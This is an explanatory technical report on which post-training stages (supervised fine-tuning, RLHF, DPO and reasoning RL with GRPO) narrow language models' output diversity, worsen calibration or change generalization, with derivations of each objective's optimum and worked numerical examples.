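# Which post-training stage degrades diversity, calibration and generalization in language models

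## The training stages and the three properties

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers train these models in two phases. Pretraining adjusts the network on a very large body of text until it predicts that text well, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests or a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. The finished model usually gives less varied answers than the base model. Its stated or implied confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, and it may do better or worse than the base model on unfamiliar inputs. Post-training has several stages, with different data and objectives, and researchers disagree about which stage causes which change.

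### What a base model predicts

A base model continues a prompt by drawing one token from its distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the word "rain" follows a certain context in 30% of cases. If a model gives "rain" probability $q$ there, and we treat everything else as one alternative, its average loss is $-0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q = 0.3$, so the loss increases whether the model overstates or understates the chance of "rain".

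This is why a base model's probabilities carry information beyond which word is most likely. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from the favoured answer whenever it stands at 70% would lower the loss, and training on that loss should find such a simple correction. It is a theorem that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. The argument also assumes that pretraining finds all the easy corrections. This assumption is fairly weak, since it does not require the model to be the best possible predictor.

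Losing this matters most to people who want to use the model as a predictor. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the text that its data collection process would have picked up. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what text would come next given that the prompt exists. A user can write the opening of a research report and sample continuations, and the spread of the samples shows how the model divides its probability among outcomes. If later training sharpens the distribution, the samples may read better, but the share that contains an outcome no longer estimates how likely that outcome is. Hubinger and colleagues also ask whether a model after reinforcement learning is still a predictor, now with a fixed condition built in, or has become something that pursues high reward. They call the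 idea that it is still a predictor the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and rate it plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is false, choosing the condition carefully gives no assurance about what the model will do.

Post-training is meant to narrow a model's output somewhat, so a fall in diversity is not necessarily damage. An assistant should not repeat claims as often as they appear on the web. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good assistant should be able to recognise it but not assert it in half of its answers.

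### What each stage trains on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss of pretraining but trains the model on example answers. When the examples are instructions with answers, it is usually called instruction tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used SFT as the first stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the SFT data held about 13,000 training prompts. The loss still rewards matching frequencies, but they are now the frequencies of the demonstrations. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but the developers trained it for 16 passes because longer training raised both the human ratings and the scores from a model of human preference.

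Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs that model of human preference, the reward model, before it can start. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 training prompts, and every ranking broke down into pairs. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training loss on a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is

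$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the target is noisy. It also contains no frequencies. A pair records which answer somebody liked better, and nothing about how often either of them ought to appear.

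The reinforcement learning itself uses prompts alone, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The model writes its own answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score better than expected, in steps that it keeps small. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

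Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the output distribution from moving away from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and also preserves diversity. In the standard recipe, though, the reference is the SFT model, not the base model, so the penalty can at best protect the diversity that remains after SFT. For the main version of InstructGPT, its developers also mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning to recover performance on public language benchmarks, so the resulting model is not the product of preference reward alone.

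Authors often use RLHF to mean all the training stages from SFT onward. Here it means only reinforcement learning against a reward model of human preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs but drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the objective above:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

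Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The updates are strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, so the model learns from answers it may never have produced. The reference is again the SFT model, if there is one. Otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference on the preferred answers with the ordinary likelihood loss, which is SFT. A result for "DPO without SFT" may therefore include an SFT step.

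Reasoning RL, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), takes its reward from a check of the final answer or of code. No human preference enters the reward. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. In the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, a verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the advantage $a_i$ is the distance of that reward from the group's average $\mu$, counted in standard deviations $s$:

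$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

With two right answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with clipping to limit how far the probabilities can move. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO uses a second network to estimate how good an answer should be, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why developers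 often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. The standard version of GRPO includes a KL penalty directly in the loss, but some developers leave it out.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. InstructGPT went through SFT and then RLHF. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, study the openly released Olmo 3 models. Two lines of these models go through SFT, DPO and reasoning RL in that order, and a third applies RL directly to the base model. The RL stage may therefore start from a base model, an SFT model or a model that has already been through DPO. It also may or may not include a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

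### Diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measure two kinds of output diversity. Per-input diversity is how much answers to the same prompt differ. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored the diversity of each set of 16 and averaged the scores. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a single set made up of one answer from each prompt. A model that always gives the same fitting answer to a given question has no per-input diversity but can have high across-input diversity. If it also uses the same tone and layout for every request, its across-input diversity falls too. In this report, diversity collapse means a large fall in output diversity from the base model to a post-trained one.

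Both quantities need a score for a set of texts, and the usual scores measure variety in either wording or meaning. Distinct n-grams measures variety in wording by counting the different runs of one to five tokens in the set. Its adjusted form, EAD, corrects for length by dividing that count by the number expected from random draws of the same total length. To measure variety in meaning, researchers convert each answer to a vector with a sentence-embedding model such as Sentence-BERT, then take the average cosine distance between pairs. A score near 0 means that the vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

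Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average the difference over pairs of answers, and subtract that average from 1. Answers that imply one another score near 0, unrelated answers score near 1, and answers that mostly contradict one another score above 1. The measure isn't meaningful for program code, so they leave code out.

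The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of different answers. From $K$ answers one builds the matrix of their pairwise similarities, divides it by $K$, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16. If the answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and with no similarity between groups, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. If fifteen answers are identical and the other has nothing in common with them, the score drops to about 1.26. A rare alternative adds little because the score weights alternatives by frequency.

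Sixteen paraphrases of a single idea would score well on distinct n-grams and badly on embedding distance, so a claim that a stage "reduces diversity" means little unless the reader knows which score was used. These scores are widely used, but it is less settled how closely they follow human judgement. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant as evidence that the measures they use agree well with human judgement, while Karouzos and colleagues cite the same evaluation as evidence that automatic measures lag behind human judges.

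### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Its confidence can be the probability of the token for the chosen letter on a multiple-choice question, or a percentage that the model writes out. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers, group them by meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one) and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. The same model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

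A reliability diagram shows the match. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

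$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.9 and 75 are right, a gap of 0.15. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.6 and 60 are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it can be low even when the confidences are useless. If the model gave all 200 answers a confidence of 0.675, its ECE would be zero, because 135 of them are right, but its confidence would no longer help anyone pick out the doubtful answers. The value also depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant, SmoothECE.

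When confidence is measured by sampling, calibration depends directly on per-input diversity. If 11 of 16 sampled answers to a question agree, the confidence is about 0.69. If a later stage makes all 16 agree, the confidence rises to 1, and the model stays calibrated only if such unanimous answers are now always right. On factual questions, a model becomes overconfident if it loses diversity without a matching gain in accuracy.

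### Generalization and pass@k

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data in source or kind. Generalization to them is usually measured by the generalization gap, the score on in-distribution test inputs minus the score on OOD inputs. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They scored each model by how often GPT-4, used in place of a human judge, preferred its summary to a reference summary.

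A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly out of distribution (OOD), so one has to read the gap together with the OOD score. A model that scores 80 in distribution and 60 out of distribution has a gap of 20, and one that scores 50 and 45 has a gap of 5, but most users would still want the first for unfamiliar inputs. "Out of distribution" is also relative to the post-training data, since pretraining on web text may well have included plenty of news.

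For problems with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ per attempt, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice one draws $n \geq k$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones and uses the unbiased estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With 4 correct answers among 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. The interest of the measure lies in how it changes with $k$. Compare a model that solves each of two problems half the time with a model that always solves one of them and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At $k = 8$ the former reaches 0.996, while the latter stays at 0.5. Pass@k thus registers variety of a useful kind, the kind that sooner or later hits a right answer, and it can fall at large $k$ while single-attempt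 accuracy rises.

### Tying a change to a stage

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of everything the developers did in between. To attribute a change to DPO, for example, researchers need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from just before and just after DPO, both descended from the same base model. They also need to test both with the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring methods. Companies seldom release intermediate checkpoints of their commercial models, so much of the evidence comes from open models or from smaller ones that researchers trained for the purpose.

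Even a clean before-and-after measurement captures the combined effect of a method and its data. Karouzos and colleagues criticize earlier work for tracing the loss of diversity to DPO in story writing, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning without examining the role of the training data. The same problem affects the instruction-following models in Kirk and colleagues' comparison, whose SFT stage imitated answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been through RLHF. If a model trained that way gives narrow answers, the cause may be supervised training itself, or it may be imitation of a model that preference training had already narrowed. Changing the method while holding the data fixed would settle this, but the stages need different kinds of data: SFT needs example answers, DPO needs pairs of answers, and reasoning RL needs only questions with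 a checker.

Kirk and colleagues added a partial control, best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so a difference between best-of-N and RLHF suggests that the optimisation is responsible, not the preferences behind it.

The order of the stages also limits what one can conclude about each, because a stage that starts from a model whose outputs already vary little has little diversity left to remove. A small drop in diversity at DPO after a large one at SFT therefore does not show that DPO is harmless. Testing that would require running the same DPO from a checkpoint whose outputs are still diverse.

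## What each training objective asks of the output distribution

Every training objective has an optimum, a distribution over answers that more training on it could not improve. The optimum shows what a stage would do to diversity and calibration if the network could represent any distribution and training continued until it reached the optimum. Real runs stop early and use finite data, so a stage can also narrow a model in ways that its optimum doesn't require. Several disputes about which objective is to blame depend on whether the narrowing comes from the optimum or from these limits of real training.

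### Supervised fine-tuning

Let $p(y)$ be the share of answer $y$ in the training data for some prompt, and $q(y)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The KL divergence is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the loss for whole answers, as for the word "rain", is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) likewise describes supervised training as minimising a divergence from the training set's distribution to the model's. At the optimum, SFT therefore makes a model's outputs only as narrow as its data. If demonstrators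 answer a prompt in five ways equally often, the model gives each answer a fifth of the time.

An SFT dataset usually has one answer per prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a model free to take any distribution then minimises the loss by giving that answer probability one. A real network does this only if it memorises the prompt-answer pairs. As long as it treats similar prompts alike, their different answers keep its distribution spread out.

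Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, examine how each fine-tuning update changes the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the token at 0.2 is the target, the update raises the target's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) by 0.8 and lowers the other three by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, all times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the target rises from 0.20 to 0.43 in one step. Every other token becomes less likely, even if it is a good alternative, so training on "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "tea". Li and colleagues object that nothing stops this before the target has all the probability.

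That objection holds when a single label is repeated. But if the data contain token $i$ with frequency $p_i$ and the model gives it probability $q_i$, the average change in its logit is proportional to $p_i - q_i$, which is zero once the model matches the data. The objection also applies when the data show only one of several acceptable continuations. Li and colleagues consider this less of a problem in pretraining, where datasets are massive. It is more likely in InstructGPT's SFT stage, which made many passes over a small dataset.

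One-sided data can narrow a model even when no training example is repeated. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with labels that always favored the same side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions.

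### Reward with and without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy $\pi$, whose expected reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from a worse answer to a better one always raises the expected reward by the same amount, so it keeps rising until the worse answer has zero probability. The optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or answers if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration and a faulty reward because it would occur even if the model tried every possible answer and the reward perfectly captured what people want.

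The KL penalty changes the optimum. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

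The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one and does not depend on $\pi$. The objective is therefore highest when $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a weak one amounts to taking the evidence almost as absolute truth. On this view, the penalty explains why RLHF can keep the fluency and diversity of the original model, though how much diversity it keeps depends on the reward values and $\beta$.

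Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.05. At the optimum, the base probabilities are multiplied by $e^{20}$, $e^{18}$ and 1, then divided by $Z$, which gives 0.925, 0.075 and less than a billionth. The effective number of answers, the exponential of the entropy, falls from 2.8 to 1.3. A goes from less than twice as likely as B to about twelve times as likely, even though people liked B almost as much.

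Calibration worsens along with diversity. If many factual questions had these same numbers and A were correct for half of them, the base model's confidence of 0.5 in A would be exactly right. The trained model's confidence would be 0.925, exceeding its accuracy by about 0.42.

The same three answers under other settings:

| Setting | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.8 |
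| β = 1 | 0.592 | 0.321 | 0.087 | 2.4 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.075 | under 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 |
| β = 0.01 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 |
| β = 0.05, rewards 1, 1 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | under 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 |
| β = 0.05, KL penalty in the reverse order | 0.874 | 0.117 | 0.010 | 1.5 |

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimum in the same way as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so two training runs with the same $\beta$ can have very different optima if their rewards are scaled differently.

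### Whether the penalized objective collapses by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that diversity is often missing from the optimum itself, so that unlimited compute and perfect optimisation would not bring it back. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

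The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally probable answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. In the example above, the same gap at $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies A's existing 5:3 lead by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The claim holds when rewards differ even slightly and the penalty is weak.

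The claim holds up less well when rewards are equal. The reward term then drops out, so the ratio of A to B stays 5:3 at every $\beta$, with an effective number of answers of 1.9. GX-Chen and colleagues still count equal rewards as a cause of collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. A correct answer that was very rare in the reference model stays rare next to a common one, however small $\beta$ gets. That is a fair criticism, but no diversity is lost, because among equally rewarded answers the optimum is exactly as varied as the reference model. They propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. B would need a reward only 0.026 higher than A's to become equally likely.

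Their own experiment with equal rewards shows more collapse than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model favoured from the start. The optimum would have kept the original ratio, so the formula rules out the shift towards 2 in the runs that settled there. In those runs at least, the training process itself must have caused the collapse.

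The same researchers saw little collapse in a more ordinary setting. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on prompts from real chats, then counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative questions. The average fell from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the standard error of about 0.25. The semantic diversity score fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in wording rose. A model can therefore stay diverse after a training run of practical length, even if the objective's theoretical optimum is narrow.

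*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that the model cannot collapse because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability. But a nonzero probability can be negligible in practice. At $\beta = 0.05$, answer C's probability is positive but so small that a user would need more than a billion samples to expect to see it once.

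Researchers also disagree about the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is a reverse KL divergence, which textbooks describe as mode-seeking because a simple model fitted to a distribution with two peaks covers one and misses the other. They describe the forward divergence as "mass-covering". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers working on reasoning RL have focused on the reverse form and overlooked alternatives that could protect pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the textbook description applies when the model is too rigid to fit both peaks, such as a single bell curve. A flexible model can match a two-peaked target under either divergence. A forward penalty also has a different optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes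 the probabilities sum to one. For A, B and C at $\beta = 0.05$, this gives an effective number of 1.5 instead of 1.3. Switching the order preserves somewhat more diversity here, but the reward gap and the weak penalty cause most of the narrowing.

### Majorities and familiar text in preference data

RLHF takes its rewards from a model of human choices, and those choices add pressures of their own. The reward model's loss fits $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$ to the share $s$ of people who prefer A to B. Putting that into the ratio above gives

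$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model finds A and B equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A as often as people prefer it. At $\beta = 0.05$, a 51% majority becomes 69% of the answers, and a 60% majority becomes 99.97%, even though the reward model measured the minority's support correctly. Karouzos and colleagues call this near-loss of the minority's answer "preference collapse" and credit a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues with tracing it to the KL-regularized objective. The reference model also distorts the result. If it favours A by 5:3, a 60% majority becomes 71% even at $\beta = 1$.

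Preference collapse starts from a real difference in what people want. Typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), needs no such difference. Their hypothesis is that annotators favour familiar, fluent text, and that text of this kind is also what a base model finds probable. We can write the learned reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality, $r(y) = u(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, with $\alpha$ for the strength of the bias. The optimum becomes

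$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, which sharpens them. Suppose A, B and C are equally good. With $\alpha = \beta$, the power is 2, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the power is 11, and A gets 99.6% of the probability. For creative prompts, where many answers may be equally good, this sharpening would be an important cause of narrowing. The bias would be in the preference data, so it would affect every method that trains on the same pairs.

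### Direct preference optimization on finite pairs

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to solve for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, $\beta\log Z$ cancels, leaving the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues. With enough labels on every possible pair, minimising this loss would produce the RLHF optimum, including preference collapse and any typicality bias in the labels.

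If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for A is 60%. But actual datasets cover a few pairs per prompt, often with one label each. If the only label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the margin between A and B grows, so no finite margin is optimal. $\beta$ then affects how quickly the probabilities change but no longer determines their optimal values.

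The loss also depends only on the margin, not on the absolute probability of either answer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.3 each, leaving 0.4 for everything else. Training could move them to 0.5 and 0.05, or to 0.2 and 0.02. The loss is the same because the ratio is 10 in both cases, but in the second case the preferred answer has become less likely and the probability of everything else has risen from 0.4 to 0.78. Karouzos and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025) for this effect, called likelihood displacement, in which probability shifts to unintended outputs. They also cite an analysis by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which an imbalance in DPO's gradient suppresses rejected answers.

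Displacement can raise or lower diversity, because the displaced probability may spread over many answers that annotators never compared or concentrate on one. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so those answers are never scored and no later update corrects them. The theory of DPO's optimum therefore describes a DPO checkpoint less accurately than the theory of RLHF describes an RLHF model that has trained for long enough.

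### Reasoning RL with a right-or-wrong reward

Every right answer earns a reward of 1, so the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalising. The right answers therefore keep their relative proportions. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 9. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is 148, which raises the odds to 16.5 to 1 and the success rate to 94%. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum converges to the base model with its wrong answers removed and everything else rescaled, which he calls the filtered model.

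The filtered model would lose diversity only by dropping errors. On any problem it was trained on, its pass@k would be at least as high as the base model's for every $k$. If pass@k at large $k$ falls on such problems, the ideal optimum is not the cause.

One candidate is the absence of the penalty. Karouzos and colleagues note that the RL stage of Olmo 3 ran without one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, without the penalty, any distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers is optimal. A model that always writes the same correct proof scores 1, and so does a model that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred correct proofs. Which of these distributions the model ends up with therefore depends on the course of training.

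Training favours whichever right answer is ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the drift for a model that has one adjustable logit per answer and follows the exact gradient:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B,$$

where $a$ is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average reward. Return to A, B and C with rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8 and both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, but A's term is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ and B's is $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. A pulls further ahead although B is just as correct. The policy's own probability multiplies each answer's update, so the leader gains more.

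If two correct answers start with equal probability, the exact gradient keeps them equal, so only sampling noise can separate them. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) shows this in a simulation with two groups of answers that have equal reward and equal starting probability. The groups drift apart when each update uses a finite number of samples, but stay equal with infinitely many. Once a group's expected count falls below one sample per update, it rarely recovers. Lochab and colleagues find the same pattern in a toy model with three correct answers, where GRPO starts from a uniform distribution and collapses onto an arbitrary one of the three. With eight samples per question, a solution with probability 0.01 has a 7.7% chance of appearing at least once, and its probability falls whenever training reinforces other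 solutions without it.

Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is inevitable needs two qualifications. First, they state that their equation also holds with a KL penalty. The equation describes the reward term, but the penalty adds its own gradient, and the optimum of the combined objective preserves the base ratio between A and B. Second, the drift weakens as accuracy improves. The advantage of a right answer falls from 0.2 when C has a fifth of the probability to 0.01 when C has 1%. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the decline is gentler, from 0.5 to 0.1. How far a model collapses therefore depends on how long its developers keep training it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates continue to concentrate probability after accuracy has levelled off.

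Dymetman adds that even a penalized run may miss the filtered model because a real network cannot represent it exactly. He compares imperfect candidates in a toy problem with five outputs, three of them valid. The filtered model would give the valid outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate keeps almost these proportions and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 0.88 on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. With his numbers, the concentrated candidate scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in validity then outweighs the penalty for lost variety. This also narrows the disagreement over forward and reverse KL, since the textbook warning about mode-seeking applies to models that cannot fit the target, and how far a large language model falls short of fitting it is an empirical question.

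Calibration depends less on different routes to the same correct answer than on different final answers. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two answers is right, and on questions of this kind the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. The expected rewards are then 0.6 and 0.4. Without a penalty, the optimum is to give the first answer every time, with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$ and a base model that was calibrated at 0.6, the confidence is still 0.99. A reward for accuracy alone is not a proper scoring rule, so Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that pretraining calibrates whole answers doesn't apply to it.

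### Predictions for each stage

If this theory is right, two SFT runs that differ only in their data should differ in diversity, and the run whose answers come from one teacher or share one style should lose more of it. Extra passes over a small dataset should reduce diversity further. Calibration should follow the demonstrations, so a model trained to imitate overconfident answers should become overconfident. The loss function alone gives no reason to expect diversity to collapse during SFT.

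RLHF should narrow a model more when reward gaps are large relative to $\beta$, even on prompts where people barely prefer one answer to another. This fits the results of Dierking and colleagues, whose models became harder to steer toward the opposing view as the KL penalty weakened, in both RLHF and DPO runs. However, Hubinger and colleagues caution that an explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a given KL distance. If so, the length of training would matter as much as $\beta$. For DPO, the theory predicts that the relative probabilities of the compared answers will change, but not whether overall diversity will rise or fall.

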